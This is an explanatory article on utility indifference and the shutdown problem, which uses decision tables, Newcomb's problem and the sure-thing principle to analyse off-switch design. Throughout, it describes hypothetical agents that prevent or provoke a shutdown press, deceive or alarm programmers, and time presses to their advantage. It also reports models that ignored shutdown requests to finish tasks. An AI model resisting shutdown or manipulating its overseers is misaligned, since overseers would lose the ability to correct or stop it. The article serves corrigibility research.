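# Utility indifference when an agent's acts change the probabilities of states

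## Decision tables and the problem of an agent with a shutdown button

Utility indifference is a way of designing an artificial agent's goals so that the agent gains nothing by causing or preventing some chosen event, usually the pressing of a shutdown button. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed the method. It draws on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know what its choices will lead to. Most decision theorists have had human choosers in mind. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) calls the branch that asks how we want artificial agents to behave, and how to build agents that behave that way, "constructive decision theory". Utility indifference belongs to that branch. Most of the method's difficulties concern agents whose own acts change how likely the event is, or what else tends to happen along with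 it.

### Acts, states and outcomes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* introduces the standard vocabulary with the example of someone deciding whether to take an umbrella on a long walk. The *acts* are the walker's options, taking the umbrella or leaving it at home. The *states* are the ways the world may be that affect the result, here rain or no rain. An act and a state together determine an *outcome*, such as getting wet. Each outcome has a *utility*, a number that measures how much the walker prefers it to the alternatives, and each state has a probability, which most decision theorists interpret as the walker's degree of belief.

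| | Rain (probability 0.6) | No rain (probability 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry but encumbered: 5 | dry but encumbered: 5 |
| Leave the umbrella | wet: 0 | dry and unencumbered: 10 |

The *expected utility* of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Taking the umbrella has expected utility 5, since the outcome is the same in either weather. Leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. The theory recommends the act with the highest expected utility, so the walker should take the umbrella. In symbols,

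$$EU(A) = \sum_o P_A(o)\,U(o),$$

where $P_A(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ on the supposition that the agent performs act $A$.

One reading of that supposition uses *conditional probability*. The probability of rain given dark clouds is the probability of clouds and rain together, divided by the probability of clouds. If dark clouds have probability 0.6, and clouds with rain 0.54, then rain given clouds has probability 0.9. Decision theorists disagree about whether an agent should treat its own acts as evidence about the world, as it treats clouds. The dispute makes no difference for the umbrella, because carrying one neither affects the weather nor indicates what it will be, so the 0.6 at the head of the first column applies to both rows. Leonard Savage's 1954 theory, the best-known account of choice under uncertainty, has this feature built in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's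 *Decision Theory* (2015) explains that Savage's states are features of the world that the agent "has no control over". The assumption that the choice of act does not affect the states is called act-state independence, and it can easily fail when an agent has a shutdown button.

The sizes of the utilities matter as well as their order. If the walker instead assigns 8 to being dry and unencumbered, 4 to being encumbered and 2 to being wet, the ranking of the outcomes stays the same, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4. The only changes that never affect the recommended act are multiplying every utility by the same positive number and adding the same constant to all of them. Adding a constant to only some of the utilities can change the recommendation, and the problem with shutdown buttons begins with such a change.

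### Why an agent would interfere with its off-switch

An agent that maximises expected utility can have a reason to avoid shutdown even if nobody designed it to want to survive. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the example of an agent whose goal is to make paperclips. The agent will make fewer paperclips if someone switches it off, so any act that lowers the chance of a successful switch-off raises the expected number of paperclips. Adding a shutdown routine to the agent's code will not solve the problem permanently if the agent can edit that code. The routine also reduces the expected number of paperclips, so a good enough search for ways to make more will find the option of deleting it.

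In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) were not satisfied with the natural patch of subtracting utility whenever the agent deceives its programmers or blocks the button. An agent with such a penalty still gains by changing what the programmers believe, so it has an incentive to look for ways of doing so that the penalty doesn't define as deception. Soares and colleagues wanted a design in which the incentive to resist shutdown never arises.

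Current language models usually stop when told to. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, inserted shutdown requests into recorded tasks and found that seven models failed to comply in 0.8 to 3.6 per cent of cases, depending on the kind of task; the worst single result was 11.7 per cent. In 12 to 26 per cent of the failures, the model's stated reason was that the task came first, which is roughly the paperclip agent's reason. But these models have no explicit utility function, so the figures are at best indirect evidence about agents that have one.

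The argument that an agent's goals give it reason to resist shutdown may also have limits. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that an agent may have many goals, including respect for human preferences, and that a request to stop is evidence that continuing would do harm. Such an agent might shut down willingly. This is a fair objection to predictions that future systems will resist shutdown in a catastrophe. It is a weaker objection to work on the design problem, which is to find what programmers could add to keep the button working even if they got the agent's goal wrong.

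### The three-step model

Soares and colleagues reduced the problem to three steps. The agent performs a first act $a_1$, makes an observation $o$ that shows whether the programmers have pressed the button, and then performs a second act $a_2$, which may amount to shutting down. A utility function $U(a_1, o, a_2)$ assigns a number to the whole sequence.

The agent plans backwards. For every combination of first act and observation it works out the best second act, $A_2(a_1, o)$. It then picks the first act with the highest expected utility, given what it would go on to do:

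$$A_1 = \underset{a_1}{\operatorname{argmax}} \sum_o p(o\,;a_1)\; U(a_1, o, A_2(a_1, o)).$$

Here $p(o\,;a_1)$ is the probability of the observation if the agent performs $a_1$. One can still draw this as a table, with first acts as rows and "press" and "no press" as columns, but each row now needs its own probabilities. (The word "state" can mislead here. In much of the later literature, as Thornley warns, it means the condition of the environment at a given moment, where decision theorists mean a way the world could be.)

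The programmers have two utility functions. The first, $U_N$, is their attempt to describe the normal work they want done. They want a shutdown button because they do not fully trust this description. The second, $U_S$, rewards shutting down. They must combine the two into a single $U$ that meets five desiderata: (1) the agent should shut down if the programmers press the button; (2) it should have no incentive to prevent the press; (3) it should have no incentive to cause the press; (4) it should build successors and sub-agents only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands; and (5) it should otherwise maximise $U_N$. Soares and colleagues knew of no function that satisfies all five. More than a decade later, *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override of AI agents, still treats designing an agent that is stably indifferent to correction as an unsolved problem.

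### Why a simple switch fails

The obvious way to combine $U_N$ and $U_S$ is to have $U$ equal $U_N$ if nobody presses the button and $U_S$ if somebody does. In the simplest version, $U_S$ gives a fixed payoff $c_{high}$ for shutting down after a press and a smaller one, $c_{low}$, for anything else. The agent therefore shuts down after a press, which satisfies the first desideratum.

On its own, $U_S$ represents the same preferences whatever the two constants are, as long as $c_{high}$ is the larger. Inside the switch, their values matter, because before the press the agent compares $c_{high}$ with the value of normal work. If the two differ, the agent has something to gain by influencing whether the button is pressed.

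Suppose that normal work is worth 10 and that the programmers will press the button with probability 0.5 if the agent doesn't interfere. The agent can also talk them out of pressing it, which lowers the probability to 0.1, or alarm them, which raises it to 0.9. Either kind of interference takes time away from the work, which is then worth only 9 if they don't press the button. The last three columns give the expected utility of each first act for three values of the shutdown payoff.

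| First act | Probability of a press | Value of work if no press | Shutdown pays 2 | Shutdown pays 10 | Shutdown pays 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 0.5 | 10 | 6 | **10** | **15** |
| Prevent the press | 0.1 | 9 | **8.3** | 9.1 | 10.1 |
| Cause the press | 0.9 | 9 | 2.7 | 9.9 | **18.9** |

When shutdown has a utility of 2, preventing the press is the best act, with an expected utility of 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 2 = 8.3, against 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6 for leaving the button alone. The agent gives up some of its work to protect the rest. When shutdown has a utility of 20, causing the press is best, at 18.9 against 15. The agent does what the programmers would like only in the middle case.

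The first two theorems in *Corrigibility* are the general form of these failures. Take any act that costs the agent something under $U_N$ and lowers the probability of a press. Theorem 1 is that there is a threshold such that, if $c_{high}$ lies below it, the agent prefers that act to the default. The threshold is

$$\zeta = v_N(a_1^-) - \frac{p(\text{no press}\,;a_1^*)\;\chi}{\delta},$$

where $v_N(a_1^-)$ is the value of the preventing act if no press comes, $\chi$ is its cost compared with the default act $a_1^*$, and $\delta$ is the amount by which it raises the probability of no press. In the example, preventing the press moves 0.4 of probability from a branch worth $c_{high}$ to a branch worth 9. It also costs 1 in the half of cases where nobody would have pressed the button anyway. The agent breaks even when 0.4 × (9 − $c_{high}$) = 0.5, which puts the threshold at 7.75.

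Theorem 2 covers the opposite case. For any costly act that raises the probability of a press, a large enough $c_{high}$ makes the agent prefer that act. With the numbers above, $c_{high}$ must exceed 10.25. Soares and colleagues thought this fault potentially very dangerous, although it may look milder because the agent ends up switched off. The button exists so that programmers can stop an agent that behaves badly, so an agent that wants the press but cannot reach the button may behave badly on purpose to make them press it.

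Thorstad leaves the ban on causing shutdown requests out of the problem because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe may do well to encourage its own shutdown. That seems right for an agent that reports a danger, but the agent in the last column has no danger to report and provokes the press because a press is worth 20 to it. The two kinds of agent can't be distinguished just by what they give up and how they change the probability of a press. Soares and colleagues make a similar concession about prevention. An agent might spend extra effort making sure that a sub-agent obeys shutdown commands, which reassures the programmers so that they don't press the button. The agent gives something up to lower the probability of a press, but this is hardly manipulation. The theorems need only the assumption that some manipulative acts involve giving something up to change the probability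 of a press.

### From a fixed payoff to indifference

In the example, any shutdown payoff between 7.75 and 10.25 keeps the agent from meddling. If the penalty for meddling is 0.1 instead of 1, the safe range shrinks to between 9.775 and 10.025, and as the penalty approaches zero, the range narrows to exactly 10. Soares and colleagues choose this payoff for the simple model by setting $c_{high}$ equal to the most utility the agent could get from normal work, so that the agent gains nothing by steering towards either branch.

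Thornley's theorems suggest that an agent would rarely end up balanced like this by luck, and they apply to more than just expected-utility maximisers. The first shows that, when the agent's meddling changes only the chance of a press and six conditions on its preferences and foresight hold, any preference for or against the press will make the agent try to cause or prevent it. The second implies that useful agents will have many such preferences. Thornley imagines an agent that discovers between 0 and 5 facts in either a short life or a long one, and that prefers more facts to fewer when the lengths are equal. There are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. If the agent's preferences are transitive, do not depend on which other options are available, and leave no two options incomparable, it can lack a preference in at most 6 of the pairs.

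So the programmers have to build the balance in, and a constant shutdown payoff will not maintain it. They would need to know in advance how much the agent can achieve, and that changes while the agent works. Suppose they set the shutdown payoff at 10, which at first gives the agent no reason to touch the button. If the agent then wins a lottery that makes its normal work worth 30, leaving the button alone has an expected utility of 20, while preventing the press, again at a cost of 1, has 27.1. If a setback instead cuts the value of the work to 3, causing the press has an expected utility of 9.2, while leaving the button alone has 6.5.

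Armstrong proposed adding a correction term to $U_S$ instead of a constant. The term changes with the agent's prospects to keep the expected utility after a press equal to the expected utility without one. The agent is then indifferent to the press and would not give up even a small amount of work to make one more or less likely.

Utility indifference removes the agent's reward for shifting probability between the columns of the table, but the agent can still shift it. Unlike the walker with the umbrella, who can't affect the weather, an agent that can cause or prevent a button press can also choose the circumstances in which it does so. This raises the question of what indifference assumes about the agent's influence over the press.

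## What it means for states to be independent of acts

The walker with the umbrella needed only one probability of rain, because it was the same for both acts. The agent with the shutdown button needed three probabilities of a press, one for each act. Decision theorists describe the walker's situation by saying that states are independent of acts, but the phrase can stand for any of three assumptions:

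- The formal assumption is that an act is a function from states to outcomes, and that one probability measure over the states serves for every act.
- Probabilistic independence is the condition that $P(S \mid A) = P(S)$ for every state $S$ and act $A$. Learning which act the agent performs would not change the probability of any state.
- Causal independence is the condition that no act influences which state obtains.

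A decision problem can satisfy one of these conditions and violate another, so it matters which one a shutdown button's design relies on.

### One probability measure for every act

Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, illustrated the formal assumption with an omelette. Five good eggs are in the bowl, and a sixth may be good or rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to check, or throw it away. Breaking the egg into the bowl is the function that assigns a six-egg omelette to the state "good", and no omelette and five wasted eggs to the state "rotten". For Savage, the act is this function, so two acts with the same outcome in every state count as one.

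Savage set out axioms for preferences among such functions. Anyone whose preferences obey them ranks acts by expected utility, for some utility function $u$ and exactly one probability measure $P$. For a table with columns $s_1, \dots, s_n$,

$$EU(f) = \sum_i P(s_i)\,u(f(s_i)).$$

Savage uses the same probability measure $P$ for every act. $P$ assigns probabilities to sets of states, and "the cook breaks the egg into the bowl" is not a set of states, so the conditional probability $P(s \mid f)$ of a state $s$ given an act $f$ is undefined.

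Savage meant the states to lie outside the agent's control, but his mathematical framework does not guarantee it. He defines a state as "a description of the world, leaving no relevant aspect undescribed", which does not exclude descriptions that the agent can make true or false. Suppose an analyst takes "press" and "no press" as the states and gives a press the probability 0.5 whichever act the agent chooses. With a shutdown payoff of 2, leaving the button alone has an expected utility of 6, while preventing and causing the press each have 5.5. With a payoff of 20, the figures are 15 and 14.5. The analyst concludes that the agent never meddles, whatever the payoff. This conclusion follows from Savage's method but is false, because the real agent can change the probability of a press.

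The remedy is to choose better states. Savage considered a cook who doesn't know whether one rotten egg will spoil a six-egg omelette. He replaced the two states, in which the egg is good or rotten, with four that also specify whether a rotten egg would spoil the omelette. The analyst could likewise use states that specify how the programmers would respond to each act. David Lewis called such states dependency hypotheses. But someone has to notice that the first set of states was wrong, and they can't learn this from the formal assumption.

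The single measure also has to cover acts that nobody could perform. Gaifman and Liu (2015), in *Context-Dependent Utilities*, point out that Savage's proof needs a constant act for every outcome, meaning an act that has that outcome in all states. One such act would produce a good six-egg omelette even when the sixth egg is rotten. They show that two constant acts are enough for problems with finitely many acts, events and outcomes. This removes the need for most of the impossible acts, but they still use one measure for all acts.

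### Dominance and disarmament

One act *dominates* another if it has a better outcome in every state. Dominance is attractive because it seems to settle a decision without probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it, so he had better not study. The student overlooks that studying makes passing more likely.

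*Commonplaces and Comments 5* (2011), a blog post on the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision*, recounts a graver case from the book. A country must choose whether to keep its nuclear weapons. Advocates of disarmament may argue that war would be less terrible and peace would be better without the weapons. The following utilities are one way to fill in the argument.

| | War | Peace |
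|---|---|---|
| Arm | 0 | 80 |
| Disarm | 10 | 100 |

If the probability of war is the same either way, disarming has an expected utility between 10 and 20 higher than arming, whatever that probability is. But a believer in deterrence may think that war has a probability of 0.1 if the country arms and 0.5 if it disarms. Arming then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 80 = 72, and disarming has one of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 100 = 55. Jeffrey concluded that the argument from dominance also needs the premise that "the probabilities of the conditions are the same" whichever act the country chooses.

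Jeffrey also described how an advocate of disarmament could defend that premise. Weapons may deter an enemy and so make a deliberate war less likely, while making an accidental war more likely by the same amount. The choice would then have a large causal influence on war without changing its probability, so causal influence doesn't imply probabilistic dependence. Even if the premise is false, disarming is still better with the utilities above as long as it raises the probability of war to no more than about 0.31. The believer in deterrence has shown that dominance doesn't establish the conclusion, but the conclusion may still be true for other reasons.

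The shutdown problem has nearly the same structure. Leaving the button alone is better than preventing the press if the button isn't pressed, and equally good if it is, yet an agent with a shutdown payoff of 2 prevents the press.

Jeffrey's own theory replaces Savage's single probability for each column with the probability of the state given the act. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, says that Jeffrey wanted to handle states that depend on acts, but without using causally loaded concepts. Jeffrey therefore treated acts, states and outcomes all as propositions with probabilities. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities given that the proposition "I perform this act" is true. This correctly gives 72 for arming and 55 for disarming. The theory does not distinguish acts that bring about a state from acts that are merely evidence for it.

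### Newcomb's problem

In 1969 Robert Nozick published a problem, devised by the physicist William Newcomb, in which what the agent should do depends on that distinction. A transparent box holds \$1,000. An opaque box holds either \$1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. In *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, Schmidtz and Wright (2008) suppose that the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time.

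| | Predicted one box | Predicted both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | \$1,000,000 | \$0 |
| Take both boxes | \$1,001,000 | \$1,000 |

With conditional probabilities, the expected value of taking one box is 0.9 × \$1,000,000 = \$900,000, and the expected value of taking both is 0.1 × \$1,001,000 + 0.9 × \$1,000 = \$101,000. But the predictor has already acted, so the agent's choice can't change what is in the box. Whatever probability the agent gives to the million being there, taking both boxes yields \$1,000 more. The prediction is causally independent of the choice but probabilistically dependent on it.

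*Evidential decision theory*, of which Jeffrey's is the standard version, uses the conditional probabilities and favours taking one box. *Causal decision theory* counts only what the act would bring about and favours taking both. The main argument for taking one box is that people who do so end up richer. Causal decision theorists answer that the predictor has set up a situation that rewards irrational people.

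Nozick's example of a hereditary disease supports the causal side. Joe doesn't know which of two men is his father. One of them carried a gene that causes a fatal disease and also inclines people to academic life. Joe would prefer to be an academic, but becoming an athlete would be evidence that he lacks the gene. Nozick thought it would be wild to choose athletics for this reason, since Joe's choice can't change who his father is.

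Schmidtz and Wright agree about Joe, but they would take only the opaque box if they couldn't rule out that their choice influenced the prediction. With the sums above, a very small doubt is enough to justify this. Taking one box gains \$799,000 if the choice influences the prediction and loses \$1,000 if it doesn't, so the agent breaks even when the probability of influence is 1 in 800.

Jeffrey himself came to doubt that Newcomb's problem is a genuine decision. In Jeffrey's chapter *Decision*, the complaint is that the problem supplies too much information. Write $A$ for taking one box and $B$ for the million being in it, and let $p = P(B \mid A)$, $p' = P(B \mid \text{not-}A)$ and $q = P(A \mid B)$. Then

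$$\frac{P(A)}{P(\text{not-}A)} = \frac{q\,p'}{(1-q)\,p}.$$

If the predictor's 90 per cent accuracy holds in both directions, so that $p = q = 0.9$ and $p' = 0.1$, the right-hand side is 1. The agent must then assign a probability of exactly 1/2 to taking one box, and deliberating can't change that. Jeffrey argued that in a normal decision, the probabilities of states given acts stay fixed while the probabilities of the acts change. The objection works only against versions of the problem that fix $q$ as well as $p$ and $p'$. The calculation that favours one box uses only $p$ and $p'$, so the two theories still conflict.

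A shutdown button could easily put an agent in the same position. Suppose the programmers run a copy of the agent on Monday and use what it does to decide whether to press the button on Tuesday. On Tuesday the agent can no longer influence their decision, but its act is good evidence of what the copy did, and so of what they decided. The press therefore depends on the agent's act evidentially but not causally.

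### The sure-thing principle

Savage's best-known principle, the sure-thing principle, is a form of dominance reasoning and has the same difficulty. For example, a businessman is considering buying a property and thinks the next presidential election is relevant. He finds that he would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would win, so he decides to buy without knowing who will win. Savage thought that hardly any other principle of decision outside logic was so readily accepted.

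He did not adopt it as an axiom in this form, because words such as "knowing" would have needed axioms of their own. His postulate P2 uses only preferences between acts. Baccelli and Hartmann (2023), in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, state it compactly. Let $f_E h$ be the act that has the outcomes of $f$ if the event $E$ occurs and the outcomes of $h$ if it doesn't, and let $\succsim$ mean "is at least as good as". Then for all acts $f, g, h, h'$ and every event $E$,

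$$f_E h \succsim g_E h \iff f_E h' \succsim g_E h'.$$

The two acts on the left have the same outcomes outside $E$, and so do the two on the right. P2 requires that a preference between such acts depend only on their outcomes in $E$, where they differ. An agent that maximises expected utility with a single $P$ satisfies P2 because the two acts have the same outcomes with the same probabilities outside $E$, so that part of the sum is equal for both and doesn't affect which is preferred.

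The agent with the shutdown button violates P2 if the states are "press" and "no press". Leaving the button alone and preventing the press have the same outcome if the button is pressed, so under P2 the size of the shutdown payoff shouldn't affect the preference between them. But the agent prefers to prevent the press when the payoff is 2 and to leave the button alone when it is 10. This isn't irrational, because preventing the press makes the agent less likely to receive the shutdown payoff, so the size of that payoff affects the comparison. If a press had probability 0.5 under every act, raising the payoff from 2 to 20 would add 9 to the expected utility of every act, and the agent's behavior wouldn't change. The programmers need to balance the two branches only because the probability of a press depends on what the agent does.

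Many people take a looser rule from the story of the businessman: choose $A$ if it is better given $E$ and better given not-$E$. The difference hardly matters within Savage's framework. Baccelli and Hartmann prove that, for complete and transitive preferences, P2 is equivalent to a similar dominance condition, in which one compares two acts on each cell of a partition while holding their outcomes elsewhere the same. But the looser rule is stated without functions or a single measure, so people can apply it to any act and any event, including events that the act makes more likely.

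Jeffrey (1982), in *The Sure Thing Principle*, altered Savage's story to show what goes wrong. The election is now for mayor, and the businessman believes that buying the property would improve the Democrat's chances. Pearl (2016), in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, adds that the businessman thinks the Democrat would be a disaster for the city. Suppose buying is worth 10 if the Republican wins and 3 if the Democrat wins, while not buying is worth 8 and 1. Buying is better by 2 in both cases. But if buying raises the Democrat's chances from 0.3 to 0.7, its expected utility is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 3 = 5.1, which is lower than the expected utility of not buying, 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 1 = 5.9.

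A little algebra separates the gain from the loss. Write $P_A(E)$ for the probability of $E$ if the agent does $A$, and $P_B(E)$ for its probability if the agent does $B$. Then $EU(A) - EU(B)$ equals

$$P_B(E)\,[u(A,E) - u(B,E)] + P_B(\text{not-}E)\,[u(A,\text{not-}E) - u(B,\text{not-}E)]$$
$$+\;[P_A(E) - P_B(E)]\,[u(A,E) - u(A,\text{not-}E)].$$

The looser rule takes into account only the first line, which is 2 for the businessman. The second line is the effect of making $E$ more likely. When $E$ is a Democratic win, this effect is 0.4 × (3 − 10) = −2.8, so the total is −0.8.

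The second line is zero if the act does not change the probability of $E$, or if the agent, having done $A$, gets the same utility whether or not $E$ occurs. Utility indifference is meant to secure the second condition. If neither factor is zero, the looser rule is not guaranteed to hold, because for any act that changes the probability of $E$, some choice of utilities makes the rule fail. In this sense, Pearl was right to say on the blog Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice (2016) that causal independence is a necessary condition for the principle.

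### Where Jeffrey and Pearl differ

Jeffrey reviewed about thirty years of attacks on the sure-thing principle, the dominance principle and a related independence axiom, and concluded that these principles are acceptable if and only if they are suitably qualified. He qualified the sure-thing principle by requiring that states be independent of acts. Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causal reasoning, calls this requirement "overkill". Since Jeffrey's theory has only ordinary probabilities, it can't distinguish an act that changes a state from one that is merely correlated with it.

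Pearl's *causal sure-thing principle* applies whenever

$$P(E \mid do(A)) = P(E \mid do(B)),$$

where $do(A)$ means that someone brings the act about from outside, as opposed to observing that it has happened. If $E$ is equally probable under both interventions, and the agent prefers $A$ to $B$ knowing $E$ and also knowing not-$E$, then it ought to prefer $A$ when it knows neither. The proof takes one step. Expected utility is a weighted average of the utilities given $E$ and given not-$E$, and the weights are the same for both acts.

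A medical file with invented numbers illustrates the disagreement. In it, doctors mostly gave a drug to mildly ill patients.

| Patients who recovered | Mild illness | Severe illness | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the drug | 64 of 80 (80%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 68 of 100 |
| Did not take it | 18 of 20 (90%) | 24 of 80 (30%) | 42 of 100 |

Among both mildly ill and severely ill patients, those who took the drug recovered less often than those who did not, yet they recovered more often overall. This pattern is known as Simpson's paradox, and the mathematician Colin Blyth turned it into a betting game. A gambler chooses whether to draw a random patient from those who took the drug or from those who did not, and wins a dollar if that patient recovered. If the gambler knew how ill the patient was, whether mildly or severely, the gambler would prefer one who had not taken the drug. Without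 knowing this, the gambler should still draw a patient who took it, because the probability of winning is then 0.68 instead of 0.42.

Blyth told Pearl that the game worried Savage at first, and that Savage later denied it was a counterexample. Pearl insists that it is a counterexample, but only to Savage's informal version. The gambler's choice changes the probability that the drawn patient was mildly ill from 0.2 to 0.8, so the causal principle doesn't apply. Savage could also have replied that the severity of illness in "the patient I bet on" depends on the gambler's act, so it is not a proper state.

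Suppose that a doctor is deciding whether to give the drug to a new patient, and that differences in severity fully explain the paradox. Giving the drug doesn't change how ill the patient already is, so Pearl's principle applies. The doctor should withhold the drug, since it lowers the chance of recovery by 10 percentage points whatever the severity. But taking the drug and being mildly ill are strongly correlated in the file, and Pearl objects that Jeffrey's qualification would exclude this case along with the gambler's.

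This seems a little unfair to Jeffrey, whose probabilities are the decision-maker's own degrees of belief and need not match the frequencies in a file. A doctor who has examined the patient learns nothing more about the illness from her own decision to prescribe. She therefore regards severity as independent of the act, and Jeffrey's version of the principle applies as well. The two versions clearly differ only where an agent's choice remains evidence about a state even while the agent is making it. In Newcomb's problem, Pearl's principle implies taking both boxes, while Jeffrey's qualification makes the principle inapplicable.

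### The same probability with different correlations

Pearl's condition is weaker than full causal independence. He calls it "probabilistic, not individualistic," meaning that an act may change which individuals fall under $E$ as long as the overall probability of $E$ stays the same.

The probability of an event by itself is its *marginal probability*. The probability that several events occur together is their *joint probability*. Suppose a referee tosses a fair coin and the agent has to put a second fair coin beside it. The agent can toss the second coin, or look at the first and lay the second down with either the same face or the opposite face up.

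| Act | Both heads | Only the first heads | Only the second heads | Both tails | Second coin heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toss it | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Match the first coin | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Oppose the first coin | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The last column gives the marginal probability that the second coin shows heads, which is the same in every row. The marginal probability for the first coin is also the same in every row. A bet that pays 10 if the second coin shows heads is therefore worth 5 whatever the agent does, but a bet that pays 10 if the coins match is worth 5, 10 or 0, depending on the act. The second coin passes both the probabilistic test and Pearl's test, although two of the three acts let the agent decide which face it shows.

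In Savage's framework, an act can't change the probability that two coins both land heads while leaving each coin's own probability of heads the same. His states are complete descriptions, so "both heads" is itself an event, and the single measure gives it the same probability under every act. Checking only that the agent can't change the probability of a button press therefore establishes much less than Savage assumed. Researchers call an event *unriggable* if its expected probability is the same whatever policy the agent follows, and this condition also concerns the marginal probability.

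The difference can matter a great deal to an agent whose utility function has two branches. Suppose its work goes well half the time, and finishing it would then be worth 20. The other half of the time it goes badly, and finishing it would be worth nothing. The programmers press the button with probability 0.5. If the press has no connection with how the work is going, the work they leave running and the work they interrupt are both worth 10 on average. If the agent can arrange for them to press exactly when the work is going badly, the probability of a press is still 0.5, but the work they leave running is worth 20 and the work they interrupt is worth nothing.

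## How the division into states can change the verdict

A *partition* divides the possibilities into cells, exactly one of which is true. The states along the top of a decision table form a partition, but the same situation always has others, so an analyst has to choose one. A decision rule is *partition sensitive* if its verdict can depend on that choice, and *partition invariant* if it gives each act the same expected utility on every partition.

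### The same exam in two tables

Suppose that passing the exam adds 10 to the utility of the student who thought studying was wasted effort, and that studying subtracts 2. He takes "pass" and "fail" as his states and gives each a probability of 0.5, whether or not he studies.

| | Pass (0.5) | Fail (0.5) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | 8 | −2 | 3 |
| Idle | 10 | 0 | **5** |

If the student passes with probability $p$ whatever he does, idling is worth $10p$ and studying is worth $10p - 2$, so idling is better for every value of $p$.

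He could instead choose states that specify how the result depends on what he does.

| | Passes either way (0.2) | Passes only by studying (0.5) | Fails either way (0.3) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study | 8 | 8 | −2 | **5** |
| Idle | 10 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Now studying has the higher expected utility. The student's beliefs can be the same in both tables. In the three-state table, he passes with probability 0.7 if he studies and 0.2 if he idles. If he thinks it 60 per cent likely that he will study, his overall probability of passing is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.5, as in the pass/fail table. So he is right that he has an even chance of passing, but he is wrong to use that figure in both rows, because it understates his chance if he studies and overstates it if he idles.

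Both tables apply Savage's formula, with one fixed probability for each state, and Lewis noticed that such a rule can fail badly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, all acts come out equal if every possibility within a state has the same utility. In the exam example, this would happen if studying did not itself lower utility. Passing would be worth 10 and failing 0 in both rows, so studying and idling would each score 5, however much studying raised the chance of passing.

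Requiring states to be independent of acts doesn't always settle the verdict, because causal and probabilistic independence can pick out different tables. In Newcomb's problem, the contents of the opaque box are causally independent of the choice, and if the states are the possible contents, the fixed-probability rule favours taking both boxes. Whether the prediction is right is probabilistically independent of the choice, and if the states are "right" and "wrong", the rule favours taking one box. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* presents the whole dispute between evidential and causal decision theory in this way. Evidential theorists require probabilistic independence, causal theorists require causal independence, and each side accuses the other of the student's mistake.

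### Jeffrey's formula and why it is invariant

Jeffrey's solution lets the student keep any states he likes, as long as he uses the probability of each state given the act:

$$V(A) = \sum_i P(S_i \mid A)\,V(A \,\&\, S_i).$$

On the pass/fail partition, studying is worth 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × (−2) = 5 and idling is worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0 = 2. On the three-state partition, the student's decision to study gives him no evidence about which state is true, so the probabilities remain 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and the values are again 5 and 2.

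This agreement is no accident. Let $w$ stand for a possible world, a way things could be that settles everything the student cares about, and let $u(w)$ be its utility. The value of any proposition $X$ is the average utility of the worlds, with their probabilities given $X$ as weights:

$$V(X) = \sum_w P(w \mid X)\,u(w).$$

Take any partition $S_1, \dots, S_n$, leaving out cells that have zero probability given $A$. Then

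$$\sum_i P(S_i \mid A)\,V(A \,\&\, S_i) = \sum_i P(S_i \mid A) \sum_w P(w \mid A \,\&\, S_i)\,u(w)$$

$$= \sum_w u(w) \sum_i P(w \,\&\, S_i \mid A) = \sum_w P(w \mid A)\,u(w) = V(A).$$

The first line substitutes the definition of $V$. The second multiplies the two conditional probabilities and sums over the cells. Because each world lies in exactly one cell, this sum leaves just $P(w \mid A)$, which does not depend on the partition.

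The states needn't have anything to do with the exam. Suppose the student divides the possibilities by whether the morning of the exam will be warm or cool, and thinks the weather has no bearing on his result. Studying then has a value of 5 on either kind of morning, and that value is an average over passing and failing. Savage's formula can't use such averages, because it requires a definite outcome in every cell. Briggs (2014), in *Lecture 3*, gives two conditions that together guarantee that Savage's formula and Jeffrey's agree: the states must be probabilistically independent of the acts, and each act must have exactly one possible outcome in each state. The pass/fail partition violates the first condition, and the weather partition violates the second.

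*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* does without separate states by using the possible outcomes themselves as the partition. The agent then only has to ask how likely each outcome is given the act. This helps with choices such as £10 for certain against a coin toss for £20, where "heads" and "tails" are not a partition because nobody will toss the coin if the agent takes the £10.

But a rule can give the same answer on every partition and still give the wrong one. Suppose a classmate believes that studying has no effect on the result, but that the sort of person who studies is also the sort of person who passes. The only two states he considers possible are passing whether or not he studies and failing whether or not he studies. The first has probability 0.7 given that he studies and 0.2 given that he idles. Jeffrey's formula again yields 5 for studying and 2 for idling on every partition,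 because the conditional probabilities are the same as the student's. Yet studying would lower his utility by 2 and, he believes, would have no effect on whether he passes.

If the classmate also thinks he is 60 per cent likely to study, his overall probability of passing is 0.5. A causal decision theorist would then draw the same pass/fail table for him that misled the student, with 5 for idling and 3 for studying. We cannot tell from the numbers alone which of them should use it.

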